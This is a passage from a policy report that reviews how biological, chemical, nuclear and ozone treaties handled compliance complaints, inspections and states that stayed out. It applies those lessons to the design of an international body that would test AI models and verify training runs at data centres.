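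The delegates saw no need to send anyone to Cuba. Some thought the meeting had left matters unresolved, while others thought that holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (1997). Members could send comments for another month, and Soutar and six vice-chairmen had until the end of the year to clarify what they could, but they reached no definite conclusion. A field study might have traced the pattern of the infestation, as the Sverdlovsk team did with the deaths, but by August the insects had been spreading for about eight months.

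### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia told the Security Council that the United States was running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. UN disarmament officials repeatedly answered that they knew of no such programme. Russia objected, correctly, that these officials relied on Ukraine's own reports and could not check them, but this was not evidence that the programme existed.

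Russia went through the whole procedure in less than five months. In June it sent questions to Ukraine and the United States and called a consultative meeting, which 89 states attended in September. Both governments responded at the meeting, and most delegations that took a clear position rejected the allegations, but the meeting ended without consensus. On 24 October Russia made the first complaint under Article VI and attached a draft resolution. The draft would have created a commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia and the United States but not Ukraine, to investigate and report by 30 November.

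When the Council voted on 2 November, Russia and China were in favour, the United States, Britain and France were against, and the ten other members abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022) summarises the debate. Among the abstaining states, Mexico thought that Russia had not supplied the evidence Article VI requires, and that no commission could do the work in 28 days. Norway objected that the state making the complaint had also written the resolution about it. Ghana wanted a compelling initial case before any formal investigation, and the United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how to use Article VI. China answered that Russia's questions remained open and that a fair investigation could resolve them.

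Whether the Western votes could have counted as vetoes is uncertain. According to The Trench, the vote was procedural and therefore not subject to veto, as the Council's president announced only that the draft had failed to get enough votes. This is weak evidence, because a draft with two votes in favour would have fallen short whether or not vetoes applied. Before the vote, Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) treated the draft as an ordinary resolution, which a permanent member could have vetoed.

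Russia's complaint seems to have deserved to fail, but the procedure would not have handled a good complaint much better. Russia had collected its documents in territory it occupied, where no independent party could confirm their origin. Investigators would have needed Ukraine's permission to visit the laboratories, and fighting might have kept them away. They also had no agreed rules on samples, documents or witnesses. Any future complainant will have the same difficulties, however strong its evidence.

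### Accusations without a judge

Governments can also publish accusations without asking anyone to rule on them. The U.S. State Department (2025) reports to Congress each year on whether other countries keep their arms control promises. Its April 2025 report covers four states under the Biological Weapons Convention.

| State | American finding | Main grounds given | The state's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
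| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | It never dismantled the Soviet programme, is renovating an old military laboratory, and leaves its military sites out of its reports | Denies having biological weapons or an illegal programme |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | A dedicated national programme, and the ability to produce and engineer germs | Filed one report, in 1990, with nothing to declare |
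| China | Raises concerns | Military research on toxins, and no evidence that it destroyed an earlier programme | Files every year but has never reported an offensive programme |
| Iran | Raises concerns | Research on toxins and related substances at institutions with military links | Has reported defensive studies but denied having a biodefence programme |

The State Department usefully separates "is in violation" from "raises concerns". But readers outside the American government cannot test the more serious findings, because the public text describes conclusions and refers to further information at a higher classification. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports Russia's denial. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* quotes a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman who, when the 2021 edition came out, complained of a "lack of any conclusive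 evidence" and dismissed it as "information noise". Given the Soviet record, a Russian denial carries little weight, but the complaint about evidence is fair.

The United States held no talks with Russia or Iran about these suspicions in 2024. In May of that year, it unilaterally imposed sanctions on three Russian state bodies and four companies that it linked to chemical and biological weapons.

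Russia also makes such accusations. In May 2026 its ambassador in Geneva accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Germany did not file its annual report that year, the first time it had missed one in 40 years, and the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* treats this as grounds for suspicion. A missing report is very weak evidence of a weapons programme, but Germany could easily have avoided giving Russia the argument by filing it.

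### What the chemical weapons inspectors can do

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1993 ban, has inspectors and much stronger powers. A member that suspects another can demand a challenge inspection, which the accused state has no right to refuse, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain. On paper it works like this:

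1. The accuser names the site and the rule it thinks the other state has broken.
2. The Executive Council, with 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop an abusive request. It can do so only by three quarters of all its members, which means 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It may take up to 108 hours after that to let them inside the site's perimeter.
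4. The inspectors have up to 84 hours. The host can restrict what they see to protect its secrets, much as the draft biological protocol would have allowed.
5. The Council examines the inspectors' report and decides whether the state broke the rules. If it finds that the accuser abused the procedure, it can consider making the accuser pay.

The important difference between the OPCW and the Security Council is that an OPCW inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. At the Security Council, an accuser needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member to start an investigation.

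No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site where another member is suspected of cheating. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. An inspection that finds nothing could also make a guilty state look compliant, as the United States argued about the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but members have never tested whether a powerful state would let the inspectors in.

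*Breaking (Bad) Biotech* (Giordano 2026) describes a finding that European governments reported at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026: the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny involved the use of epibatidine, a nerve poison from dart frogs. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both cover toxins, but accusers naturally prefer the chemical treaty because it has inspectors. Stricker (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, called for OPCW inspections at suspect Russian sites. She argued that if Russia refused, other members should suspend its voting rights and agree on joint penalties. A refusal would at least be a public breach of a clear duty, which the Biological Weapons Convention does not impose.

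The OPCW has had more success in finding out who used chemical weapons in Syria. From 2015 it investigated this jointly with the UN under a Security Council mandate, until Russia vetoed the renewal in 2017. Britain and other members then took the matter to the OPCW's own conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24, more than the two thirds it needed, to let the OPCW identify those responsible. Russia, Syria and Iran voted against. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team found in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. A year later, the conference suspended Syria's voting rights.

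The majority vote allowed the OPCW to establish the facts, but did little to make anyone accept them or to punish the culprits. The Trench notes that Russia, Iran and China rejected the OPCW's findings on Syria and accused other members of politicising its work. OPCW teams got much better access in Syria only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

The IAEA has similar limits. Its inspectors gather evidence, its 35-member Board of Governors votes to judge that evidence, and the Security Council decides on sanctions. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear sites. The Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the group exposed the sites.

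### How much an alarm is worth

Even a fair procedure can convict honest states if the evidence is poor. Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 sites, 50 of which are cheating, and their check flags 80 percent of the cheating sites and 10 percent of the honest ones. It will flag 40 cheating sites and 95 honest ones, so only about 30 percent of the flagged sites are guilty.

A second, independent check of the flagged sites improves the result considerably. In terms of odds, the calculation is short:

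odds of guilt after *k* failed checks = (5 ÷ 95) × (80 ÷ 10)<sup>*k*</sup> = 8<sup>*k*</sup> ÷ 19

| Checks failed | Cheating sites still flagged | Honest sites still flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Three | 25.6 | 0.95 | 96% |

Waiting for two failed checks before acting makes the body more certain that a site is cheating, but it lets 18 of the 50 cheating sites escape. Passing the second check also does not clear a site that failed the first. Of the 93.5 sites that fail the first check and pass the second, eight are cheating. That is 9 percent, still higher than the average for all sites.

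The checks must also be independent, or the second adds much less. Two intelligence agencies that rely on the same informant, for example, are in effect one check. An honest data centre might also look suspicious because it does lawful secret work for an army. If half of the 95 wrongly flagged sites had a lasting feature like this, a second check that reacted to the same feature would flag all of those sites again, along with a tenth of the rest of the 95. The chance that a site flagged twice was guilty would then be 38 percent instead of 77.

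An AI testing body would watch far fewer sites, so a single mistake would matter more. If there were cheating at one of 20 large data centres, the first check would produce on average 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. Each false alarm would mean accusing a major company and probably its government. The body should therefore be more certain of guilt before it takes more severe measures. A 30 percent chance of guilt justifies asking questions and securing the records, and a 77 percent chance justifies demanding access to the site, but neither justifies a penalty.

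### Rules for an AI testing body

The body should keep fact-finding separate from judgement. Inspectors would answer a narrow question, such as whether a certain data centre trained an undeclared model between two dates, and a council of member states would decide whether what they found broke the rules. Soutar's summary of the Cuban case was a good model for the inspectors' part because it confirmed only the flight and the infestation. Russia's proposed commission would have mixed the roles by seating the accuser and one of the accused among the investigators. An accuser should be able to start a case but not choose the inspectors or write their instructions. A second complaint on the same subject should require new evidence, as The Trench proposes for Article VI.

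The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends a dedicated body to assess compliance, graded findings, and a right of appeal for accused states. Graded findings would suit AI, where the evidence will often be incomplete, because they let inspectors report an unresolved suspicion without calling a state guilty or innocent. The accused state would no doubt present "unresolved" as a victory, so the testing body should agree beforehand that this grade leads to another check.

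The OPCW has the best available rule for starting an inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object, and the accusing and accused states do not vote. A finding of guilt should require a majority in favor, perhaps two thirds, again without those two states voting. The Trench suggests a qualified majority for the Biological Weapons Convention, but acknowledges that such a vote expresses a collective opinion and does not establish a fact.

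A majority is also less convincing if most members are allies of the accuser. If an AI body consisted mainly of America's friends, a two-thirds vote against China would persuade few people in Beijing or Delhi. The body could also require the votes of, say, half the members allied with neither side. In 2022 the abstentions of Brazil, India and Kenya did more to discredit Russia's complaint than the predictable votes of the three Western powers. The hardest part will be persuading the United States and China to give up a veto. They might give it up for inspections if the council could impose only mild penalties, such as a loss of voting rights, and left sanctions to national governments.

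**Deadlines.** Cuba's case took about eight months from the accusation to the final report, which is longer than the average American lead over China in AI. A large training run may take only 90 days. A timetable for an AI body might look like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | A member files its claim; the accused state must preserve all logs, chips and copies of the model |
| 1 | Last chance for the council to stop an abusive request |
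| 3 | Inspectors reach the site, and the accused state gives its explanation |
| 14 | Inspectors report the facts |
| 21 | The council votes on a finding |
| 35 | Independent experts decide any appeal |

If a member noticed a forbidden 90-day run on day 30, the council would vote on day 51, in time to stop it. If nobody noticed until day 75, the run would be over before the vote. In that case, the body would need the power to freeze the disputed work before voting, with a copy saved so that an honest developer could resume. If one failed check were enough for a freeze, 70 percent of freezes would hit honest developers. Requiring two failed checks would reduce this to 23 percent. A state might also accuse a rival just to slow it down, and limiting the number of requests each member can make per year would help prevent this.

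Short deadlines can work only if the team, its equipment and its rights of access are in place before the first accusation. Long negotiations before the 1991 visits gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories. A developer could delete its training logs much faster than anyone can dismantle a fermenter. Members would therefore need to routinely file tamper-proof fingerprints of their records with the body, so that inspectors could check that the logs were genuine and that none were missing.

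To protect company secrets, inspectors should see only what they need to decide whether an accusation is true. A company could cover unrelated machines and let a sealed computer compare the company's logs with the fingerprints. The council would receive the answer and the reasons for it, but no weights or training methods. Companies should know these rules and practise them before an inspection, since Pfizer's alarm in 1994 still affected American policy seven years later.

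The accuser may also have secrets to protect, such as the identity of a spy who told it about a hidden data centre. The body can use such a tip to decide where to look, as the British and Americans did in Russia with what the defectors had told them. But the council should base a finding of guilt only on evidence that the accused can see and answer. This rule would let some guilty states escape. The alternative is to ask members to trust one country's intelligence service, which Russia and China would never do and which many American allies have been reluctant to do since the Iraq war.

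### When the accused state is not a member

An outside state has not promised to follow the body's rules, so it cannot cheat on them. The body has no right to enter that state's territory and no legal basis for voting on its guilt. Members may still need to know whether the state is training a model that they have agreed not to build.

The UN Secretary-General's power to investigate reported uses of chemical or biological weapons is a useful precedent, because it applies even when the accused state is outside the chemical weapons treaty. UN inspectors went to Syria in August 2013, before it joined that treaty, and confirmed within weeks that sarin had been used near Damascus. Their mandate did not let them name the culprit, which probably made it easier for Syria to admit them. Syria still had to consent to the visit, and it was under threat of an American attack by the time the team reported.

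An AI body could offer an outside state a similar bargain: neutral experts would visit to answer one question, without issuing a verdict. A government with nothing to hide might accept in order to end a damaging rumour. One that refused would lose some credibility, but the United States or China could probably tolerate that. If a state did refuse, the body would have to rely on what its members could learn from outside the country, and publish how confident it was in its findings.

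Its assessment would mainly guide the members' own decisions. If their agreement let them drop a limit on training once an outsider had overtaken them, a false alarm could end the agreement needlessly. With the error rates in the example, 70 percent of the alarms raised by a single check would be false. Members should therefore require at least two independent kinds of evidence before they relax a limit, including at least one that every member can examine for itself, such as satellite images or a chipmaker's sales records.

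## How earlier treaties dealt with states that stayed out

A state that never joined a treaty breaks no promise by ignoring it, so members have had to influence outsiders in other ways. They have offered outsiders money or a say in the rules, refused to trade with them, monitored them from abroad and inspected individual sites on their territory. In Syria's case, one member threatened force. Five regimes combined these methods differently, with very different results.

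| Regime | Main absentees | What it could still do | Pressure or reward | Who came in late, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (1972) | Israel, Egypt, Syria and five smaller states | Set a standard of conduct | Almost none | France and China in 1984, France for a say in later talks |
| Nuclear weapons (IAEA 1957, treaty 1968) | India, Israel, Pakistan, and North Korea, which left | Inspect single sites in the first three | Nuclear supplies in return for inspections | China and France in 1992, keeping their weapons |
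| Chemical weapons (1993) | Egypt, Israel, North Korea, South Sudan | Destroy members' stocks and inspect their factories | Limits on trade in some chemicals | Syria in 2013, under threat of an American attack |
| Nuclear tests (1963 and 1996) | France and China in 1963; nine essential states since 1996 | Detect all but small explosions anywhere | None in the treaties | France and China signed in 1996, after their last tests |
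| Ozone (1987) | At first China, India and many other developing countries | Cut members' production | A trade ban, money and extra time | China in 1991 and India in 1992, after the creation of a fund |

### Biological weapons: no cost for staying out

UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide for governments considering joining, lists eight states that are still outside the convention. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified it, while Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have not signed. The membership fee is hardly an obstacle, since UNODA estimates that all eight together would pay about $17,500 a year, including $11,922 from Israel, $2,954 from Egypt, and $21 each from Djibouti, Eritrea and Somalia.

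States outside the Convention would not gain much by joining either. Members can ask for help if a violation puts them in danger, take part in scientific exchanges, and apply for money to send experts to meetings in Geneva. But the Convention does not stop members from selling ordinary laboratory equipment to outsiders or buying their medicines, so an Israeli biotechnology company loses no customers because its government stays out.

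For the poorer states, joining the biological weapons treaty is probably just a low priority. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, according to NTI. Egypt, by contrast, has long refused to join the biological and chemical weapons treaties fully while Israel stays outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and no incentive offered under the biological weapons treaty would settle that dispute.

France and China were the most important states to stay out of the Convention early on. Longequeue (1984), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, a report to the French Senate, writes that France objected in 1972 that the Convention did not cover chemical weapons and had weak provisions for verification and consultation. France also refused to endorse anything from the Geneva disarmament committee, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. But in June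 1972 it passed a law banning biological weapons, so it accepted the treaty's main rule without joining.

By 1984 the joint chairmanship had ended, and members were preparing talks on stronger verification. Only members could participate fully, and Longequeue argued that France could not be content as an observer. Joining would also impose no new burden, because French law already contained the ban. The Senate's foreign affairs committee had suggested in 1972 that France would have done better to join the negotiations and press for inspections from inside. It is doubtful that this would have worked, since France did press for them after 1984 and the Convention still has none.

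China called the Biological Weapons Convention a "sham" in 1972 but joined it in November 1984. In its statement on joining, which appears in the collection *Declarations and Reservations*, China said that it had never possessed biological weapons and listed what it considered the treaty's defects, including the lack of verification and of forceful sanctions. Nobody checked China's claim that it had never possessed such weapons. According to NTI (2021), the US State Department was already disputing that claim in 2010.

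The Convention was easy to join because it required little of its members. When France and China joined, its membership came closer to universal, but the other members learned almost nothing about French and Chinese laboratories.

### Nuclear weapons: inspecting one site at a time

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes nuclear energy and carries out inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, requires most of its members to give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. A state can belong to the IAEA without joining the treaty, so inspectors have had some access to states that would not have accepted the treaty's terms.

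India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, but each has an agreement that covers particular sites or materials. Such an agreement usually comes about through trade:

1. A foreign supplier offers a reactor or fuel on condition that the IAEA can inspect it.
2. The buyer and the agency agree on a list of the items and sites that the inspections will cover.
3. Inspectors count the fuel, attach seals and install cameras at those sites.
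4. The obligation follows the material, so plutonium made in a listed reactor also comes under inspection.
5. The inspectors have no right to visit anything else.

For 2024, the IAEA concluded only that the listed material and facilities in the three countries had remained in peaceful use. For 75 other countries, it could conclude that all nuclear material, declared or not, was in peaceful use. All three countries have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm it, and they made them at sites the inspectors could not enter. United Nations (2025) records that the agency's members were already waiting in 1988 for Israel to open all its nuclear facilities.

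Inspecting only some of a country's sites can also help its weapons programme indirectly. If the country imports uranium for its inspected power stations, it can save its own uranium for bombs. Critics made this argument in 2008, when the United States persuaded the other main nuclear suppliers to exempt India from their rule against selling to states that did not open all their sites to inspection. In return, India placed 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection. The deal gave inspectors more access, but it also showed other outsiders that an attractive enough customer could get supplies without joining the treaty.

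China's case is more encouraging. It criticised the treaty for years but joined the agency on 1 January 1984 and has sat on its Board of Governors ever since, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*. It voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to inspectors under an agreement signed in 1988, and it joined the treaty in 1992. Membership gave it a vote on the agency's decisions and made foreign nuclear technology easier to obtain while it was planning its first nuclear power stations.

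China's later decision to join the treaty has several explanations. *China and Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a Thai university thesis by Nanthasakulkarn, argues that China wanted to restore its image as a responsible great power. *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, from the state broadcaster CGTN, attributes the decision to new circumstances at home and abroad in the 1980s. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the treaty. China announced its own decision two months later.

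The terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also suited China. The treaty allows the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep theirs, and China had tested one in 1964. India would have had to disarm to join. A rule that accepts the leaders' advantages can attract those leaders, but it gives a country that is still catching up a strong reason to stay out.

A state can also join the treaty for its benefits and then leave, as North Korea did. It joined in 1985, when it hoped to get Soviet power reactors, and announced its withdrawal in 1993 after inspectors found inconsistencies in its account of its plutonium. It suspended the withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it said it needed to give only the one remaining day of notice, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise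 the withdrawal as legitimate. That has had little practical effect, because the inspectors had already gone and later sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons.

### Chemical weapons: a trade ban and a threat

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and restricts which chemicals they can trade with states outside the treaty. It sorts chemicals into three lists by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. Members cannot sell outsiders chemicals on the first list, which are the most dangerous. Since 2000 the treaty has also banned trade with outsiders in chemicals on the second list, including thiodiglycol, which is used to make inks and dyes but also mustard gas. Members can still sell outsiders chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in large quantities, if the buyer's government certifies how the chemicals will be used. Members considered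 stricter rules for the third list but never agreed on them.

The prospect of these trade limits influenced even the United States. American chemical companies warned the Senate that they could lose up to $600 million in sales a year if their country stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect, and China ratified it on 25 April. The companies' figure was a lobbying estimate, and the Senate had other reasons to approve the treaty, but the trade rules gave the chemical industry a reason to support it even though the industry would have to admit inspectors.

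The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade bans have not persuaded the remaining outsiders to join. Israel, which has a substantial chemical industry, has signed but not ratified the treaty, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The banned chemicals make up a small part of world trade, and a country can often buy substitutes. Egypt and Israel evidently think their security disputes matter more, and North Korea already has so little legal trade that losing a few chemicals hardly affects it.

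Syria, by contrast, joined under threat of force. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened to bomb Syrian military targets. Russia, Syria's ally, helped arrange a deal, and Syria submitted its papers for joining on 14 September. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material, and the last of this left the country in June 2014.

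Removing the chemical weapons that Syria declared was a real achievement, since Syria could no longer use them. But the government, which had joined the treaty under threat, had not declared everything, and its air force used sarin again in 2017. The threat also worked only because Syria was far weaker than the state that made it, and no coalition could credibly threaten the United States or China in this way.

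### The test bans: what sensors can see from abroad

The negotiators of the first test ban knew that they could not detect every test. Seismic instruments of the time could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

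Neither number, three inspections or seven, came from a calculation. Suppose one of a year's *N* ambiguous tremors is a bomb, and inspectors choose *k* of them at random. Their chance of visiting the right place is *k*/*N*. With 50 ambiguous tremors, three inspections give a 6 percent chance and seven give 14 percent. If better instruments leave only ten ambiguous tremors, the chances rise to 30 and 70 percent. In this simplified case, better instruments would have helped more than the four extra inspections in dispute. According to Daley, each government had made a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, and the negotiators also still disagreed over procedure and wording.

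The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other states could detect them without inspectors. It allowed underground tests, and its members carried out more than a thousand of these over the following decades. France and China never joined, but both eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. France stopped in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice over fallout, and China stopped in 1980.

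The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It can take effect only after 44 named states, those with nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed the treaty, while China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed it. Almost 180 states have ratified it, but any one of the nine can keep it from taking effect.

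| State | Legal position | Position on testing |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed in 1996; the Senate refused to ratify in 1999 | Stopped explosive tests in 1992, but President Trump called in October 2025 for testing "on an equal basis" with other countries |
| Russia | Ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in November 2023 | Has said it will test only if the United States does |
| China | Signed in 1996, has not ratified | Stopped in 1996 by its own account, and says it supports the treaty |

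The treaty's monitoring system runs anyway, under a preparatory organisation in Vienna. The plan provides for 321 stations: 170 to detect vibrations in the ground, 11 for sound in the oceans, 60 for very low-frequency sound in the air and 80 to collect radioactive particles. Sixteen laboratories bring the total to 337 facilities, about nine in ten of which are working. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and said it would keep running them after it withdrew its ratification.

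North Korea's nuclear tests are the best evidence that a monitoring network can detect tests by a state outside the treaty. In 2006, 22 seismic stations registered its first explosion, although the blast was equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT and the network was far from finished. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected traces of radioactive xenon gas. In 2013, 94 seismic stations recorded the third test. Governments had a first estimate of its time, place and strength little more than an hour later, before North Korea announced it.

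Small nuclear tests are harder to detect. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American arms control official, accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. He said China had concealed such tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large cavity so that the ground shakes less. China denied it. The Vienna organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time, but that it can reliably detect only explosions above roughly 500 tonnes of TNT. On-site inspections could help settle such a dispute, but they will be available only once the treaty takes effect, and each would need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council.

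Daley draws two lessons from this history. First, both sides of the test-ban debate had real technical arguments, but these could not settle how much risk to accept. Opponents could always point to decoupling as a loophole and demand more certainty, while supporters could answer that it was difficult and that getting caught would have serious consequences. Second, scientists from many countries had spent two decades testing monitoring methods together before the 1996 treaty, so governments knew what the instruments could do when they agreed to it. Daley recommends similar joint tests for AI, in much shorter cycles.

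### The ozone treaty: making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. It would take effect once at least 11 states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. It took effect on schedule in January 1989, without China or India. The rule prevented any single country from blocking the treaty and ensured that members controlled enough of the market for their decisions to matter.

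The trade restrictions came in stages:

- From 1990, members could not import the listed chemicals from outsiders.
- From 1993, they could not export them to outsiders.
- Also from 1993, they could not import certain products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.
- An outside state could escape the restrictions if members found, from data it supplied, that it was following the same limits.

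The members also considered a ban on goods made with these chemicals but no longer containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with CFCs. They dropped the idea because customs officers could not have told such goods from others.

The trade ban alone might not have brought in China and India, which had large populations with few refrigerators and saw the limits as a burden that rich countries had created. In London in 1990, members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It began with $160 million for three years and would rise to $240 million if China and India joined. Developing countries also had ten extra years to meet the limits. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The threat to sales of finished products was probably more important for industrial exporters such as South Korea, which also joined in 1992. Because the money and the trade ban arrived at almost the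 same time, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

The Montreal Protocol now has 198 members, which is every recognised state and more than any of the arms control treaties. Conditions were unusually favourable because a few companies made most of the chemicals and were already developing substitutes, and because giving up CFCs made no country militarily weaker. Some cheating still occurred. Smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Using measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China.

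### Which methods could work for AI

Nuclear explosions and CFCs leave evidence that crosses borders, but an AI model leaves none, even when it becomes dangerous during training. Satellites can show that a state is building a large data centre, and perhaps how many chips it could hold, but no sensor can detect from abroad whether the model inside can design a pathogen. A testing body can examine only the models that an outsider releases or sells, not those a laboratory keeps for its own research.

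A monitoring network like the one in Vienna would therefore let members measure an outsider's capacity. Daley considers this useful as a warning, but points out that a model can also gain abilities by using more computing power when it answers, without a new training run. Besides watching data centres being built, the network would have to watch how they use their chips, which would require the outsider's cooperation.

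The arrangement with India, Israel and Pakistan could be more useful. A chip supplier could sell to an outside state on condition that inspectors may visit the data centre that receives the chips and check how they are used. The state would not have to join anything or open its other sites. As with uranium, the weakness is that a country could use the inspected imports for commercial work and its own chips for secret training. The conditions should remain in force if the buyer later ends the agreement, because a supplier cannot easily get a hundred thousand chips back.

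Belfield proposes to apply this pressure generally, by allowing only countries with certified rules for frontier AI to import advanced chips. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the specialised goods that nuclear suppliers control. This makes the chip supply chain well suited to such a restriction, but only if those few companies are in member states. Of the governments that signed the September Call or the Paris declaration, only the Netherlands hosts one of the key suppliers.

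How well a trade ban works depends on what it adds to existing restrictions. Suppose that trade in a product is worth *V* a year to an outside state, that members account for a share *s* of this trade, and that joining would cost the state *J* a year. If members have already blocked a share *e* of their part for other reasons, the state gains by joining when

*s* × *V* × (1 − *e*) > *J*

If *V* = 100, *s* = 0.9 and *J* = 40 (invented values), and there are no earlier restrictions, staying out costs the state 90. That is more than *J*, so it should join. If members already withhold 60 percent of their part, staying out costs only another 36, which is less than *J*, so the state does better outside. China is in roughly this position, because American export controls already keep many of the best chips from it whether or not it joins. *V* will also fall as Chinese companies make better chips.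 Members would regain some leverage only if they offered to lift restrictions in return for membership.

If the United States stays out, members can't use chips to put pressure on it, because it controls much of the supply. They could instead keep untested American models out of their markets, much as the ozone treaty kept out non-members' refrigerators. American companies earn a lot abroad and might press their government to cooperate, as the chemical industry did in 1997. Blocking these models would also hurt members' own businesses, which want the best models, so the European Union, Japan and Britain would have to act together and accept the harm. The exemption for outsiders that follow the rules would suit AI well, because companies could submit to the tests even if their government refused to join.

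A trade ban is much weaker against open models than against refrigerators, because anyone can download a model without it passing through customs. Members could forbid companies to sell services based on untested models, but the ban would be hard to enforce because software written with a banned model looks like any other software, just as electronics cleaned with CFCs look like any other electronics.

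Pressure on states to join also takes years to work. France and China joined the Biological Weapons Convention 12 years after it opened for signature, and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty after 24. China took four years to join even the ozone treaty, despite its funding and trade ban. If AI keeps advancing at its present pace, several generations of models will appear in that time, so members cannot rely on an outsider eventually joining to protect them from its next model.

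The founders can at least avoid making the body's existence depend on rival states joining. If its treaty needed ratification by every state on a list, as the 1996 test ban does, and the list included the United States and China, each would have a veto. Under the ozone treaty's two-thirds rule, applied to computing power, the United States and any ten other states could bring the treaty into force, because the United States has about 75 percent of the power in the largest AI supercomputers. No group without the United States could reach two thirds, even with China. To begin without the United States, the founders would have to choose a different rule, such as a minimum number of members, and accept that the body would at first control little of what it was meant to test.

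## Terms that could bring rival states in

If a testing body starts without the United States or China, its founders need terms that each could accept later. In 2026 both governments made clear what they want from AI diplomacy and what they refuse, and they have begun to negotiate directly with each other.

### What Washington wants

The American government wants AI companies to arrange their own checks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

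- The company monitors what its models can do and how well they behave, both in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. He said AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form the internal teams and hire auditors, and that minimum standards for the controls are due a month later.

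The accord could help a testing body. If American auditors followed a common method, the body could accept their reports without sending a foreign official into an American laboratory. But an auditor can confirm that a company's controls work without measuring what its models can do, and the terms Mascellino lists do not require companies to share the results with other governments.

Trump restated his view of international rules on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report of the speech, has "globalist" instead of "robust". The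 difference matters because a president who objects only to globalist regulation might still make a deal with China. Anadolu's version seems more likely, since Trump had already attacked a "globalist scheme" at the UN in September.

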